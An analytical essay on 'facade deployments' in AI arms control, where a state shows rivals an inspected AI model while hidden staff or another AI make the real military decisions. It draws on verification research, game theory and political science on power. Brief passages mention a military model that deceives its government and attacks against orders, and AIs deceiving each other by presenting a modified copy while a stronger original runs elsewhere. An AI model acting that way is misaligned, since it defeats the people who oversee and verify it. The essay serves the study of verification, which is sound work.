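# Facade deployments: when a verified AI is shown to inspectors and the real decisions are made elsewhere

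## What is a facade deployment?

In a facade deployment, a state gives visible roles to an AI system that a rival has inspected, while another AI system or a group of people makes the decisions that the inspected system appears to make. The problem is part of AI verification, the study of how states could check each other's promises about AI. Researchers in that field have described parts of the problem, but none appears to have treated it as a whole, and "facade deployment" is not a standard term.

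Suppose two rival states, A and B, have each put an AI model in charge of air defence and of the first decisions in a military crisis. The model judges whether an unidentified aircraft is a threat, orders the interceptors to fire or hold, and chooses whether to raise the alert level when a warning comes in. Before their agreement took effect, each state let the other's experts examine its model. B's experts found that A's model is cautious. It waits for a second sensor to confirm an attack, and it does not mistake B's yearly exercises near the border for an invasion. B accepted this model, so we call it the verified model. A year later, B's inspectors visit A's command centre and find the verified model running there, connected to the radars and issuing orders. They still have to establish whether it really makes A's decisions, because no examination of the model has addressed that.

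Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, imagine a similar pair of states, bound by an arms control agreement and each relying on its own model to help it decide. They worry that a model might deceive its own government and attack against orders, but B's question arises even if A's model is entirely trustworthy. A and B have also gone somewhat beyond present practice by handing the decision over to their models. In the US Defense Department's plan for linking its command systems, as Fujimoto and Benz describe it, AI sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster.

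### What an inspection of the model can show

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the model produces useful outputs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's life into training, fine-tuning (further training to refine its behaviour) and inference (running the model to do work). During inference, a computer loads the weights onto specialised chips and uses them to calculate an output from an input such as a set of radar tracks. The output may be a sentence, a threat score or a command, but it does nothing by itself. For A's model to bring down an aircraft, a launcher's control computer or a crew with instructions to obey has to accept the output as an order.

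The prover is the state that shows it is keeping an agreement, and the verifier is the state or body that checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) took both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A and B each play both parts, as Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to require, but the problem is easier to follow with just A as prover and B as verifier.

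An inspection could establish which model A is running. When B's experts approve the weights, A gives B a cryptographic commitment, a short digital seal that reveals nothing about the file's contents but exposes any later change to them. On each later visit, B can check the running file against the seal. B could also test how the model behaves by running its own scenarios on a machine that leaks neither A's weights nor B's questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that secure chips could help with authenticity and secrecy. They were less hopeful about the tests, since the science of evaluating models was still young. Two years later, Fujimoto and Benz found no method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that end in catastrophic escalation, and no way of reading a model's inner workings that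 all experts would accept as conclusive.

So B's knowledge of the model is partial. Even if a perfect inspection revealed what A's model would output for any input, B would still not know whether A's launchers follow the output.

### Forms of facade

B wants to locate decision authority, which is the power to determine what A does, such that a different choice would have led to a different act. The hidden decision-maker is whoever or whatever holds that power without appearing in A's declaration. The verified model can lack the authority it seems to have in at least four ways.

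Another AI may make the real decisions. B sees the verified model receive radar tracks and issue orders, while a system that B has never examined controls the launchers. Harack and colleagues describe a similar case when they discuss rules that would bar AI from firing a weapon. Even if inspectors confirmed that the AI inside a device could not access the firing mechanism, a remote automated system could still send the signal to fire. They add that this arrangement is vulnerable to jamming because the weapon must stay in contact with the remote system. A fixed air defence battery connected by buried cable would largely avoid this problem.

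People may make the real decisions. A small staff reads the model's output, makes up its own mind and passes its orders down as if they were the model's. This requires no special chips or large building, and the staff can be officers who would be in the command centre anyway.

In a third arrangement, the verified model has real authority most of the time. It handles hundreds of routine interceptions, and B can see that A's actions match the model's orders. But a standing instruction transfers authority to the general staff once the alert passes a certain level. B's long record of matching orders is genuine, but it gives B very little evidence about who would decide in a crisis, which is the case B cares about, because the record includes no crises.

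Finally, someone may control the model's decisions without overruling it, by choosing the inputs it receives. If A's model orders fire only when two independent sensors report an attack, whoever controls those reports controls the order. The model has the verified weights and the launchers carry out its orders, but the decision was made before the input arrived. The boundary of this form is unclear because every command system filters its inputs, since no model could take in everything a country's sensors collect. Filtering alone is therefore not proof of a facade. A deployment becomes a facade when someone selects the inputs in order to determine the output.

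A facade deployment is a different offence from a swapped model, in which A runs other weights under the verified model's name. The remedy for a swap is to make sure that the weights in use are the ones B tested. This doesn't address a facade, because there the seal matches on every visit.

A deployment with a human in the chain is not a facade if the human's role is openly declared. If A had told B that its model only advises and that an air force general gives the orders, B might have found that less reassuring and asked for different terms, but it would have known whom to study. The deployment is a facade if A declares that the model makes the decisions when the general actually makes them.

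### Correct and complete declarations

Verification usually starts from a declaration, a confidential report in which the prover lists what it has and what it does. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check that a declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and complete, meaning that the state declared everything it had to. In their framework, a state declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and which models, data and code it ran on them. A declaration that covers only A, the AI shown to inspectors, can be correct but incomplete, because it omits the system that makes the real decisions.

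| Arrangement | Is A's record of the verified model's runs true? | What A's declaration leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI decides | Yes | The second AI and its computers |
| People decide | Yes | The people and their power to overrule |
| Authority lapses in a crisis | Yes | The instruction that moves it |
| Someone fixes the inputs | Yes | Whoever selects them, and why |
| A different model runs under the verified name | No | Possibly nothing |
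| Openly declared advisory role | Yes | Nothing |

A's statement that the model commands its air defence is false or misleading in each of the four facades, but B cannot find that out by checking the model's runs, which are all in order. Of the hidden decision-makers in the table, only the second AI would necessarily show up as missing computation. A committee of generals, for example, uses no AI chips. B might miss even the second AI, because Baker and colleagues limit their framework to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. They also built the framework for rules about models, data and code, while B's question is about a chain of command.

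Baker and colleagues also reason that a state set on cheating will cheat where detection is least likely, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If that is right, better checks on A's model add to B's safety but also make the human channel more attractive to A if it means to cheat.

Completeness is the harder property to establish in any field. Harack and colleagues argue that a state can give a credible account of what one team does but can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists. It can show its laws, and even show that it enforces them, but not that no hidden action overrides them. The International Atomic Energy Agency ran into this problem in Iraq, where its inspectors checked declared nuclear material while a weapons programme continued out of their sight.

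Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors can base their work on declared sites and people, search separately for omissions, and use inputs that exist in known, finite amounts. Chips are one such input, so the more of A's chips B can account for, the less computing power remains for anything hidden. This helps B somewhat against an undeclared AI, but not against a human channel, because a general staff's attention can't be counted the way chips can.

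### Kernel and context

Recent writing on verifiable commitments calls what B can inspect the kernel and what B cannot inspect the context. Suppose a child asks for a new video game and promises not to play it during exam week. Parent and child lock the console and the game in a safe with a time-delay lock, and the parent checks that the door holds, the timer works and the lock is not flimsy. The safe is the kernel, the mechanism that does the verifying and that the parent can examine directly. The context is everything else the parent has to believe to conclude from the locked safe that the child is keeping the promise. Even if the safe is sound, the child may play at a friend's house or buy a second console. An app that alerts the parent whenever the console starts would be another kernel. It would report a breach afterwards, whereas the safe prevents one beforehand, but it would also miss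 play at a friend's house.

For A and B, the kernel consists of the verified model's weights, the seal on them, the secure chips and the logs. The context is the belief that A's forces act only on that model's output. A swapped model is a failure of the kernel. All four facades leave the kernel sound but make the context false, so a stronger seal or a longer series of tests would not expose them.

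Much current work strengthens the kernel. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. B could learn from such records that A's model ordered an interceptor to fire at a certain moment. To judge whether the interceptor flew because of that order, B needs to know the context. That knowledge comes from looser sources, which are poor between rivals, such as how A's institutions usually behave and how far B trusts the people in them.

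B could try to shrink the context by inspecting more of A's command system, including launchers and communications. This runs into what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The openness that lets a state prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an adversary. The wiring of an air defence network is even more sensitive than a model's weights, because it could show B's air force where the network is vulnerable.

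### Where things stand in December 2026

No known agreement gives a rival's inspectors access to an AI system with military authority. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), but neither step involves inspections. Their leaders have since agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Older forms of arms control are also weakening. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

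Research is further along than diplomacy, though most of it concerns how states build and run AI rather than who commands their forces. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, with verification as a key part. The think tank IFP urges Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The newest joint work, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, sorts the available methods into those that rest on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It describes the methods as uneven in maturity and in need of more research and testing.

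In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that rules about computing in data centres could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort. They rated the verifiability of rules about AI-enabled weapons "very limited" at the time and "limited" after the same five years. Both kinds of rule could apply to A's model. It could run in a data centre, where inspectors may before long be able to confirm which model is running, but it sends its orders to weapons, where states have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out.

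## Why would a facade undo a bargain between rivals?

Rivals A and B each accept limits on their own forces only because the other does the same. If A's verified model does not decide what A does, B has limited its forces and received nothing in return. The possibility of a facade can prevent a bargain even when A is honest, because B may refuse if it cannot tell whether the verified model makes A's decisions. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help calculate how much B would have to trust A to accept the bargain.

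Suppose that in a crisis A and B must each choose whether to stand their forces down or prepare to strike, without knowing what the other has chosen. If both stand down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both prepare to strike, each gets 1. If only one stands down, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B stands down | B prepares to strike |
|---|---|---|
| A stands down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
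| A prepares to strike | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A does better by preparing to strike, no matter what B does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. B reasons the same way, so both prepare and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way out of the dilemma for players who act through computer programs. Each player submits a program that chooses the player's move. Because a program is also text, one program can read another and compare it with itself. In Tennenholtz's solution, both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

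If A and B both hand in this program, the texts match, both states stand down and each gets 3. If A hands in a different program, the texts no longer match, so B's program prepares to strike and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither state has a reason to switch. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Tennenholtz calls this version a program equilibrium because the players are choosing programs. It works in a single round, without a court to punish cheats. He also proved that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure with all the others working against it.

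Exact matching is fragile, since one extra space in A's file would turn cooperation into conflict. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that does not need an identical partner. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One of them defects unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it. This is closer to what B's experts want, because A's model need not be a copy of B's.

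All these results require that the code shown to the other side is the code that chooses the moves. Critch and colleagues say their results hold where each side can fully see the other's "true operating procedures", and in their definitions every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs needs no authority to carry out the moves. It only works out which moves the programs select, and he assumes, as game theorists usually do, that those moves then happen.

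A facade deployment breaks that assumption. These papers don't cover the consequence, but it follows from the payoffs. Suppose A hands in the matching program and keeps a small staff that can secretly overrule it. B's program finds a match and stands B's forces down, then A's staff orders a strike and A gets 5. The staff faces the original table, in which preparing to strike is better whatever B does. If B expects this, it will not stand down either, and both states get 1 again. Looking for proofs doesn't help B, because even if it correctly proved that A's program selects standing down, A would not be following its program.

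Researchers have acknowledged this gap. One online essay argued that advanced AIs might avoid conflict by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them, and a reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was genuine. One author agreed that the case for optimism can be overstated. The author knew of no paper in open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other's code, that really discusses how an agent could get enough evidence that it holds the other's actual code. The essay had assumed that advanced AIs might solve the problem in ways people cannot foresee, but the author added that they might equally find new ways to deceive each other. According to another comment, even access to the code on the device through which an AI communicates might not be enough. The device could hold a modified copy while a more powerful original ran elsewhere, which would amount to a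 facade deployment.

### Building one machine together

Tim Freeman and Wei Dai suggested that two AIs could build something new together instead of inspecting what each already had. The AIs bargain until they agree on a joint procedure for making decisions, then build a machine to run it. Each watches the construction to check that the machine contains what they agreed, so neither has to trust a copy supplied by the other. Both then transfer all their resources to the machine and shut down. Dai's later essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* builds on the same idea, that AIs could merge into one agent and so cooperate far more easily than people can.

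Dai also gave a more formal version, in which a construction service receives a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program. Each player may then transfer its resources to the machine running its program, which makes all of that player's moves from then on. Players who keep their resources play for themselves. In equilibrium, everyone submits the same program and transfers their resources. The program cooperates if all the players have done this and defects otherwise.

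In a computer tournament, the organiser can complete a transfer by refusing further moves from the player. A state's transfer would be complete only if the machine alone controlled its launchers, aircraft and crews. A could fake this with a facade, handing over its command centre and radar feeds while its launch crews still answered to the general staff. Having watched the construction does not help B here, because the machine is exactly what the two sides agreed to build. The last step of the proposal also fails. It relies on the old AIs shutting down and leaving nobody to play in their place, but a general staff goes on working. Dai acknowledged assuming that the necessary technology would exist.

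The proposal includes a safeguard against a partner that fails to transfer. The two sides could program the machine to cooperate only if both transfer. If A holds back, the machine would act exactly as B would have acted, and if B holds back, it would act exactly as A would have acted. Suppose B transfers and A openly holds back. With the payoffs above, the machine prepares B's forces to strike, and B gets the 1 it would have got anyway. If A transfers too, B gets 3, so B cannot lose by transferring, however little it trusts A.

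However, the machine can apply the safeguard only if it detects that A has not made its transfer. In a facade, A's radars send the machine data, A's command centre displays its orders, and its records show two completed transfers. The machine therefore carries out the cooperative plan with B's forces, the only ones that obey it, and B gets 0. This cannot happen in Dai's formal version, where the machine can detect whether a transfer has taken place. Between states, the safeguard protects B only against an open refusal.

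### How sure does B have to be?

Let *p* be the chance, in B's judgement, that A's apparent transfer is real. If B keeps control of its own forces, it gets 1. If it transfers them, it gets 3 when A's transfer is real and 0 when it is fake, which averages 3*p*. Transferring is better for B only if 3*p* is more than 1, so *p* must be above 1/3.

A payoff of 0 is a mild penalty for standing down in front of a rival that is about to strike. If betrayal would leave B with −10, the average from transferring is 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*). This exceeds 1 only if *p* is above 11/13, or about 85%. At −100, B would need to be about 98% sure. The general rule is

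threshold = *L* / (*L* + *G*),

where *L* is what B loses if A betrays it and *G* is what B gains if A is genuine, both compared with keeping control. In the harsher example *L* is 11 and *G* is 2. States could reduce *L* by transferring a few forces at a time, but a model that commands only a few forces also settles less of what a state does.

Suppose the machine has a chance *q* of detecting a fake before B's forces have stood down. In those cases Dai's safeguard works and B gets 1, so B's expected loss from a fake falls from *L* to (1 − *q*)*L*.

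| Chance of detecting a fake in time | Trust needed if betrayal leaves B with 0 | Trust needed if betrayal leaves B with −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 85% |
| 50% | 20% | 73% |
| 90% | 5% | 35% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The chance of detection, *q*, also affects whether A wants to fake. If B transfers and A fakes, A gets 5 if the fake goes unnoticed and 1 if it is detected, an average of 5 − 4*q*. A real transfer gives A 3, so faking is better for A only while *q* is below 1/2. Above that, even a ruthless A would do better to transfer honestly. The threshold depends on how much A gains by catching B unprepared. If that were worth 20 to A instead of 5, faking would be better until *q* reached about 89%.

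When detection is too weak to deter A, B should expect any A that cares only about these payoffs to present a fake. B will then refuse to transfer, so even an A that would have kept its word loses the bargain. To trust A, B would need a reason that isn't in the payoff table, such as A's honesty or its fear of exposure years later.

*Lying about Delegation* (Sutan and Vranceanu, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment on how often people pretend to delegate when nobody can check. Students at a French business school divided 200 units of experimental money in groups of three. A proposer could let a delegate choose the offer to a third player, choose it openly, or choose it and claim that the delegate had. If the third player accepted, the lie earned the proposer 160 units, compared with 120 for choosing openly. Proposers lied in 43% of cases, chose openly in 37% and truly delegated in 20%. Of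 the 170 claims that a delegate had decided, only 54 (32%) were true, just below even B's more lenient threshold. In another version, delegates could refuse to serve as a front, and 19% of those asked did. But more proposers tried the lie, so the share who got away with it hardly changed.

The experiment is weak evidence about how governments would behave. Its subjects were students playing for a few euros, and those who lied ran no risk of exposure and were avoiding blame for a stingy offer rather than seeking a military advantage. Still, it gives B a reason not to assume that a claim of delegation is true when lying is advantageous and checking is impossible.

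B also cannot safely treat A's secrecy as proof of cheating. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries close to war over a territory, one of which does not know how strong the other's army is. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that their country could attack. A strong country may therefore keep them out, even though proof of its strength could prevent the war. An honest A has a similar reason to keep inspectors away from its command network. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that reveals private information only to a counterpart whose device is committed to the agreed plan. But they treat this as an upper limit on cooperation that current systems cannot reach, and it also depends on each device being genuine.

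### Delegates with secret instructions

Schelling (1956) considered a closely related problem in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He imagined a company whose directors authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house and then cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The limit works because the seller knows about it and knows that nobody can change it in time. Inspecting the verified model likewise shows B the instruction, but not whether A's general staff can change it.

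Schelling observed that outsiders can undo some commitments. A buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller could then pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. In a facade, A can release itself from its commitment without any third party.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that when everybody knows the delegates' contracts, players can use delegates to reach any outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. If the contracts are secret, B cannot respond to A's instructions, so A gains nothing by holding its delegate back and does best to have the delegate act as A itself would. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that secret contracts do not work as commitments when principal and agent share the same preferences and a contract exists that solves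 the usual problems of managing an agent. An obedient general staff comes close to meeting these conditions. Katz also found that secret contracts can commit a principal when the conditions fail.

Hidden instructions can even harm the side that uses them. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran a bargaining experiment in which the player receiving an offer could act through a delegate under an arrangement the proposer couldn't see. The receiving side ended up with less, because proposers expected its delegate to give in to tough offers.

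Sometimes the visible act of hiring a delegate is enough to commit the principal. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which one player offers another either $1 or $5 and keeps the other amount. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, the second player accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. Suppose the second player can hire a delegate at some cost, and the proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. The proposer reasons that nobody would pay for a delegate who was going to accept $1 anyway, so the delegate must have orders to refuse it. The proposer therefore offers $5. The paper concludes that delegation can work as a commitment in a wide range of games even when the contract is secret.

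B can learn little about A's sincerity from an expensive and very public deployment of the verified model. The inference in the example works because hiring a delegate makes sense only if the delegate is tough. A's deployment makes sense if A is sincere and even more sense if A is not, since a successful fake gives A a payoff of 5 and an honest transfer gives 3. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that principal and delegate cannot renegotiate once the game has begun, but a facade allows them to.

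*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) may contain the economic model closest to a facade. In it, principals announce contracts with their agents in public but can always renegotiate them in secret. The announcement may still have some effect, depending on how one agent's action changes the other's best response and on how directly each side's actions affect the other principal. It can have little effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because once A has secretly taken its authority back, preparing to strike is its best choice whatever B does.

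Poor observation can also weaken a real commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a leader who moves first and a follower who sees the move through slight noise. If the follower is already certain what the leader will do, it will dismiss any surprising observation as an error. The leader then cannot influence the follower by choosing differently, so it loses the advantage of moving first. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, a small cost of looking can have the same effect as being unable to look.

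Other researchers doubt that commitment is so fragile. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on players never randomising their choices. If they may randomise, there is always an equilibrium in which a little noise does little harm. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as he predicted. The doubters seem to be right, but only about small, random errors. B can average out random noise by looking again, but a facade misleads B in the same direction every time, so repeating its checks of the model would not expose it.

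Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, identified conditions in which a delegate can help its principal even though others cannot observe the delegation. Whether the delegate helps depends partly on the chance that others will observe the delegation anyway, and on whether the players meet repeatedly. So even if inspectors could not see everything, a moderate chance of exposing the hidden decision-maker could restore part of the bargain between A and B, as it did in the calculation above.

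### Commitment devices and what surrounds them

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) surveys ways advanced AIs might make credible commitments to each other and finds serious drawbacks in all of them. Several of these drawbacks come from a commitment device's surroundings rather than the device itself. For example, even if one AI could read another's transparent code, it would struggle to verify that the other had not changed something relevant in the environment beforehand. A's standing order that moves authority to the general staff in a crisis is such a change. A could issue it years before the first inspection and leave no trace of it in the model.

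Simple automatic devices are easier to understand. Leskelä mentions Soviet systems for launching a nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. But an intelligent agent still sets up the device, and can arrange the device's environment to leave a way out. Delegating to an agent with different goals raises the same problem, because the principal first has to convince others that the delegate really has those goals and will keep them.

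Leskelä also considers an arbitrator, a much more capable system that several parties build together and use to judge whether each one's commitments are sincere. If they all watch the construction, no single party can easily bias it. The arbitrator would need far more computing power than the agents it judges, perhaps more than the resulting agreements would justify. It would probably have to rely on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour as well as its code. For A and B, that would mean studying the state as well as its model.

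Repeated dealings are the most familiar source of trust, since a state that cheats may find no partners later. Leskelä thinks this works badly when the stakes rise over time. An agent has good reason to be honest while little is at stake, even if it plans to cheat later, and a large enough victory could leave no rival to punish it.

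## What does it mean to be the one who decides?

B's inspectors need a definition of decision authority that they can test in a command centre. Economists and political scientists have long studied companies and cities in which one person signs off on decisions that another makes, and much of their work applies to A and B.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, top executives have formal authority over a company's divisions but often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, a country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

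Their explanation is that the person with the right to decide often knows too little to use it. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one would be very bad for the superior. If she learns what each project is worth, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate suggested. If only he learns it, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous and his favourite will probably do her some good. She can still overrule him but has no reason to, so he has real authority.

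Let *E* be the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. The superior then makes the real decision with probability *E*, and the subordinate makes it with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the superior is an officer and the subordinate is A's model. If the model understands the situation 90% of the time, and an officer with two minutes and one screen works it out independently 5% of the time, the officer really decides 5% of cases and the model about 86%. In the rest, neither knows enough to act. With the same rank and legal powers but an hour and a separate radar feed, the officer might raise *E* to 50%, which would cut the model's share to 45%.

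Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate. A superior who waits for the subordinate's report before starting her enquiry may have to accept it for lack of time, as outside examiners of a thesis often do. An officer facing a missile warning is in a similar position. The theory concerns employees with interests of their own, but rubber-stamping requires only that one party knows more than the other and that their aims do not conflict too sharply. To find out who holds real authority in A's command centre, B would have to learn what each person there knows and how long each has to think, which an organisation chart does not show.

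### Measuring power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They would have done so anyway, so nobody would credit him with power over them. A policeman who turns the traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl measured power as the chance of a response if someone acts in a certain way, minus the chance of the same response if they do not. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him for not reading it, the professor's power in this matter is 0.98, whereas it would be zero if the threat made no difference.

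For A's model and its launchers, the measure would be

*M* = P(launch, if the model orders fire) − P(launch, if the model orders hold).

B cannot read *M* directly from A's records. Suppose A's general staff secretly makes every decision and happens to agree with the model 95% of the time. In 1,000 incidents, the model orders A to fire in 500, and the staff launches in 475 of those. The model orders A to hold fire in the other 500, and the staff launches in 25 of those. From these records B would calculate *M* = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, although the model had no influence on the decisions.

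Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes between 1946 and 1954. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and joined it, would rank near the top. Dahl called such a senator a "chameleon", and used "satellite" for one who always copied a single powerful colleague. To tell either from a real leader, a researcher would need to observe what senators did before the vote, and such observations are rarely available.

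Timing can also help show who decides. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces new policies, with which the top officials immediately comply. An investigation then shows that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of them first. B would likewise want to know whether A's general staff settled on an order before the model produced it. The model's log could show when the model answered, but a hidden staff has strong reason not to keep a log that B can read.

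Inspectors would learn more by changing the model's output while leaving the situation alone. If they could reverse an order during an exercise and see whether the launchers followed it, they would measure the model's influence directly. But they would have measured it only in an exercise, when A knew they were watching.

### Dahl's test for a hidden ruling group

B also needs to guard against its own suspicions. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl complained that people can make it almost impossible to disprove the claim that a small group secretly runs things. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, a believer can say that covert leaders stand behind them, and behind those another group, and so on. B could reason about A in the same way. After clearing the general staff, it could suspect the president's office, then the president's friends.

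Dahl's remedy was to look at key decisions where the supposed rulers want something different from any other likely group, and to see whether the rulers regularly prevail. The test requires real disagreement, because if everyone wants the same thing, the result does not show who decided. B would have to name a suspected hidden decision-maker and find cases where it and the verified model favoured different acts. If A's forces followed the model each time, B would have much less reason for suspicion.

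Occasions when the verified model and A's general staff disagree may be hard to find. B can calculate what the model would choose if A lets it run the model on the same inputs, but it has to guess what the general staff wanted. A can also avoid open disagreements while inspectors are present. Statistical tests of A's conduct might detect some of the remaining disagreements, but crises are too few to provide much data.

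### Keeping questions off the agenda

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl's method misses people who use their power to keep a matter from coming up for decision. In a follow-up article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to safe issues.

One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples comes from Dahl's own study of New Haven, Connecticut. The mayor worked with a citizens' commission that never vetoed his proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had virtually no power. They replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. Dahl had noted the mayor's skill in estimating what the commission would accept.

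A's general staff could use the verified model in this way without overruling it. The staff might ask which battery should engage an aircraft and follow the answer, but decide for itself whether to raise the alert level. Or it might ask which of three airfields to strike after deciding for itself to strike, which is the choice that matters to B. The model would pass Dahl's test on every question it received, and B's copy of the log would show that the staff followed every answer.

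B could therefore start from A's conduct instead of the model's log. It can list the acts it observes, such as changes of alert or movements of forces, and look in the log for the question that led to each. If an act has no matching question, the model did not decide it. This check fails when the staff choose to do nothing. If the model would have recommended calling off an exercise near the border, but nobody asked it, B just sees the exercise go ahead as planned.

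The objection weakens Dahl's test more than his definition. Lukes (2021) observes in *Power* that the definition itself does not require an open conflict. Whoever chooses the questions has a share of decision authority, because they could have changed what A did by choosing different ones.

### The parts of a decision

These arguments suggest dividing a decision into five parts, any of which A could leave in hidden hands.

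| Part | In A's air defence | Evidence that someone else controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Radar tracks and intelligence reports reach the model | Reports go missing or change on the way, and the model's order changes with them |
| Question | The staff asks the model to choose among certain options | A acts on matters that never reached the model |
| Choice | The model orders fire or hold | The act stays the same when the model's order changes |
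| Execution | Launcher computers and crews carry out the order | Crews wait for another voice before they obey |
| Override and replacement | A commander can cancel the order, or engineers can install another model | The act changes when the order does not, or the model goes out of service after an unwelcome answer |

If A's government can replace the model as soon as it gives an unwelcome answer, the model decides only while the government likes its answers. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior delegates formal authority only when the subordinate's choice is final, for example when an employee's contract gives an irrevocable right to make a particular decision.

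No decider controls all five parts. A president does not choose which reports arrive overnight, and does not fly the aircraft. So B cannot demand that the verified model do everything. For each class of acts the agreement covers, B can ask first that A's act depend on the model's choice, and second that no undeclared party be able to change the act, whether by replacing the model, overruling it, controlling what it sees or is asked, or interfering with execution. B could test the first condition by experiment. The second is a form of completeness and much harder to establish, but without it the first offers little protection.

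### Four hard cases

Suppose an officer has approved all 600 of the model's recommendations this year. If the officer would have approved the opposite recommendations just as readily, the model decides and the officer's approval is a formality. If the officer checked each recommendation and would have blocked a bad one, the two share authority. The 600 approvals are consistent with both cases. To tell which is true, B needs to know how the officer responds to a bad recommendation, and a good model may not have made any.

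An override that no commander has ever used is just as ambiguous. Lukes stresses that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to exercise. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the "rule of anticipated reactions" with a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. Congress approves them all, but that does not show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, A's engineers could have trained the model, before B saw it, to recommend what A's commanders would accept. The override would then stay unused because the commanders were already getting the decisions they wanted. It might also stay unused because no commander would dare to use it, or because superiors save their interventions for important matters, as Aghion and Tirole suggest.

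B should therefore count an override as authority even if it has never seen one used. An override's powers matter more than how often a commander uses it. One that can only stop a launch is much less alarming to B than one that can order a launch against the model's advice. A might reasonably insist on keeping a stop-only override in case the model malfunctions.

If A's leader follows the model except in war, "Who decides in A?" has no single answer. Dahl thought that questions about power rarely do. He criticised a study of a large Southern city for asking which leaders would be needed for a major project without separating taxes, schools and new industry. His Senate rankings show why the separation matters, since six of the twelve senators with the most apparent influence on tax and economic policy fell into the bottom group on foreign policy. A's declaration should likewise cover interceptions,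 alert levels and attacks separately. If it openly states that the leader takes over in war, the arrangement is not a facade, but B would still have gained little from a bargain meant to restrain A in war.

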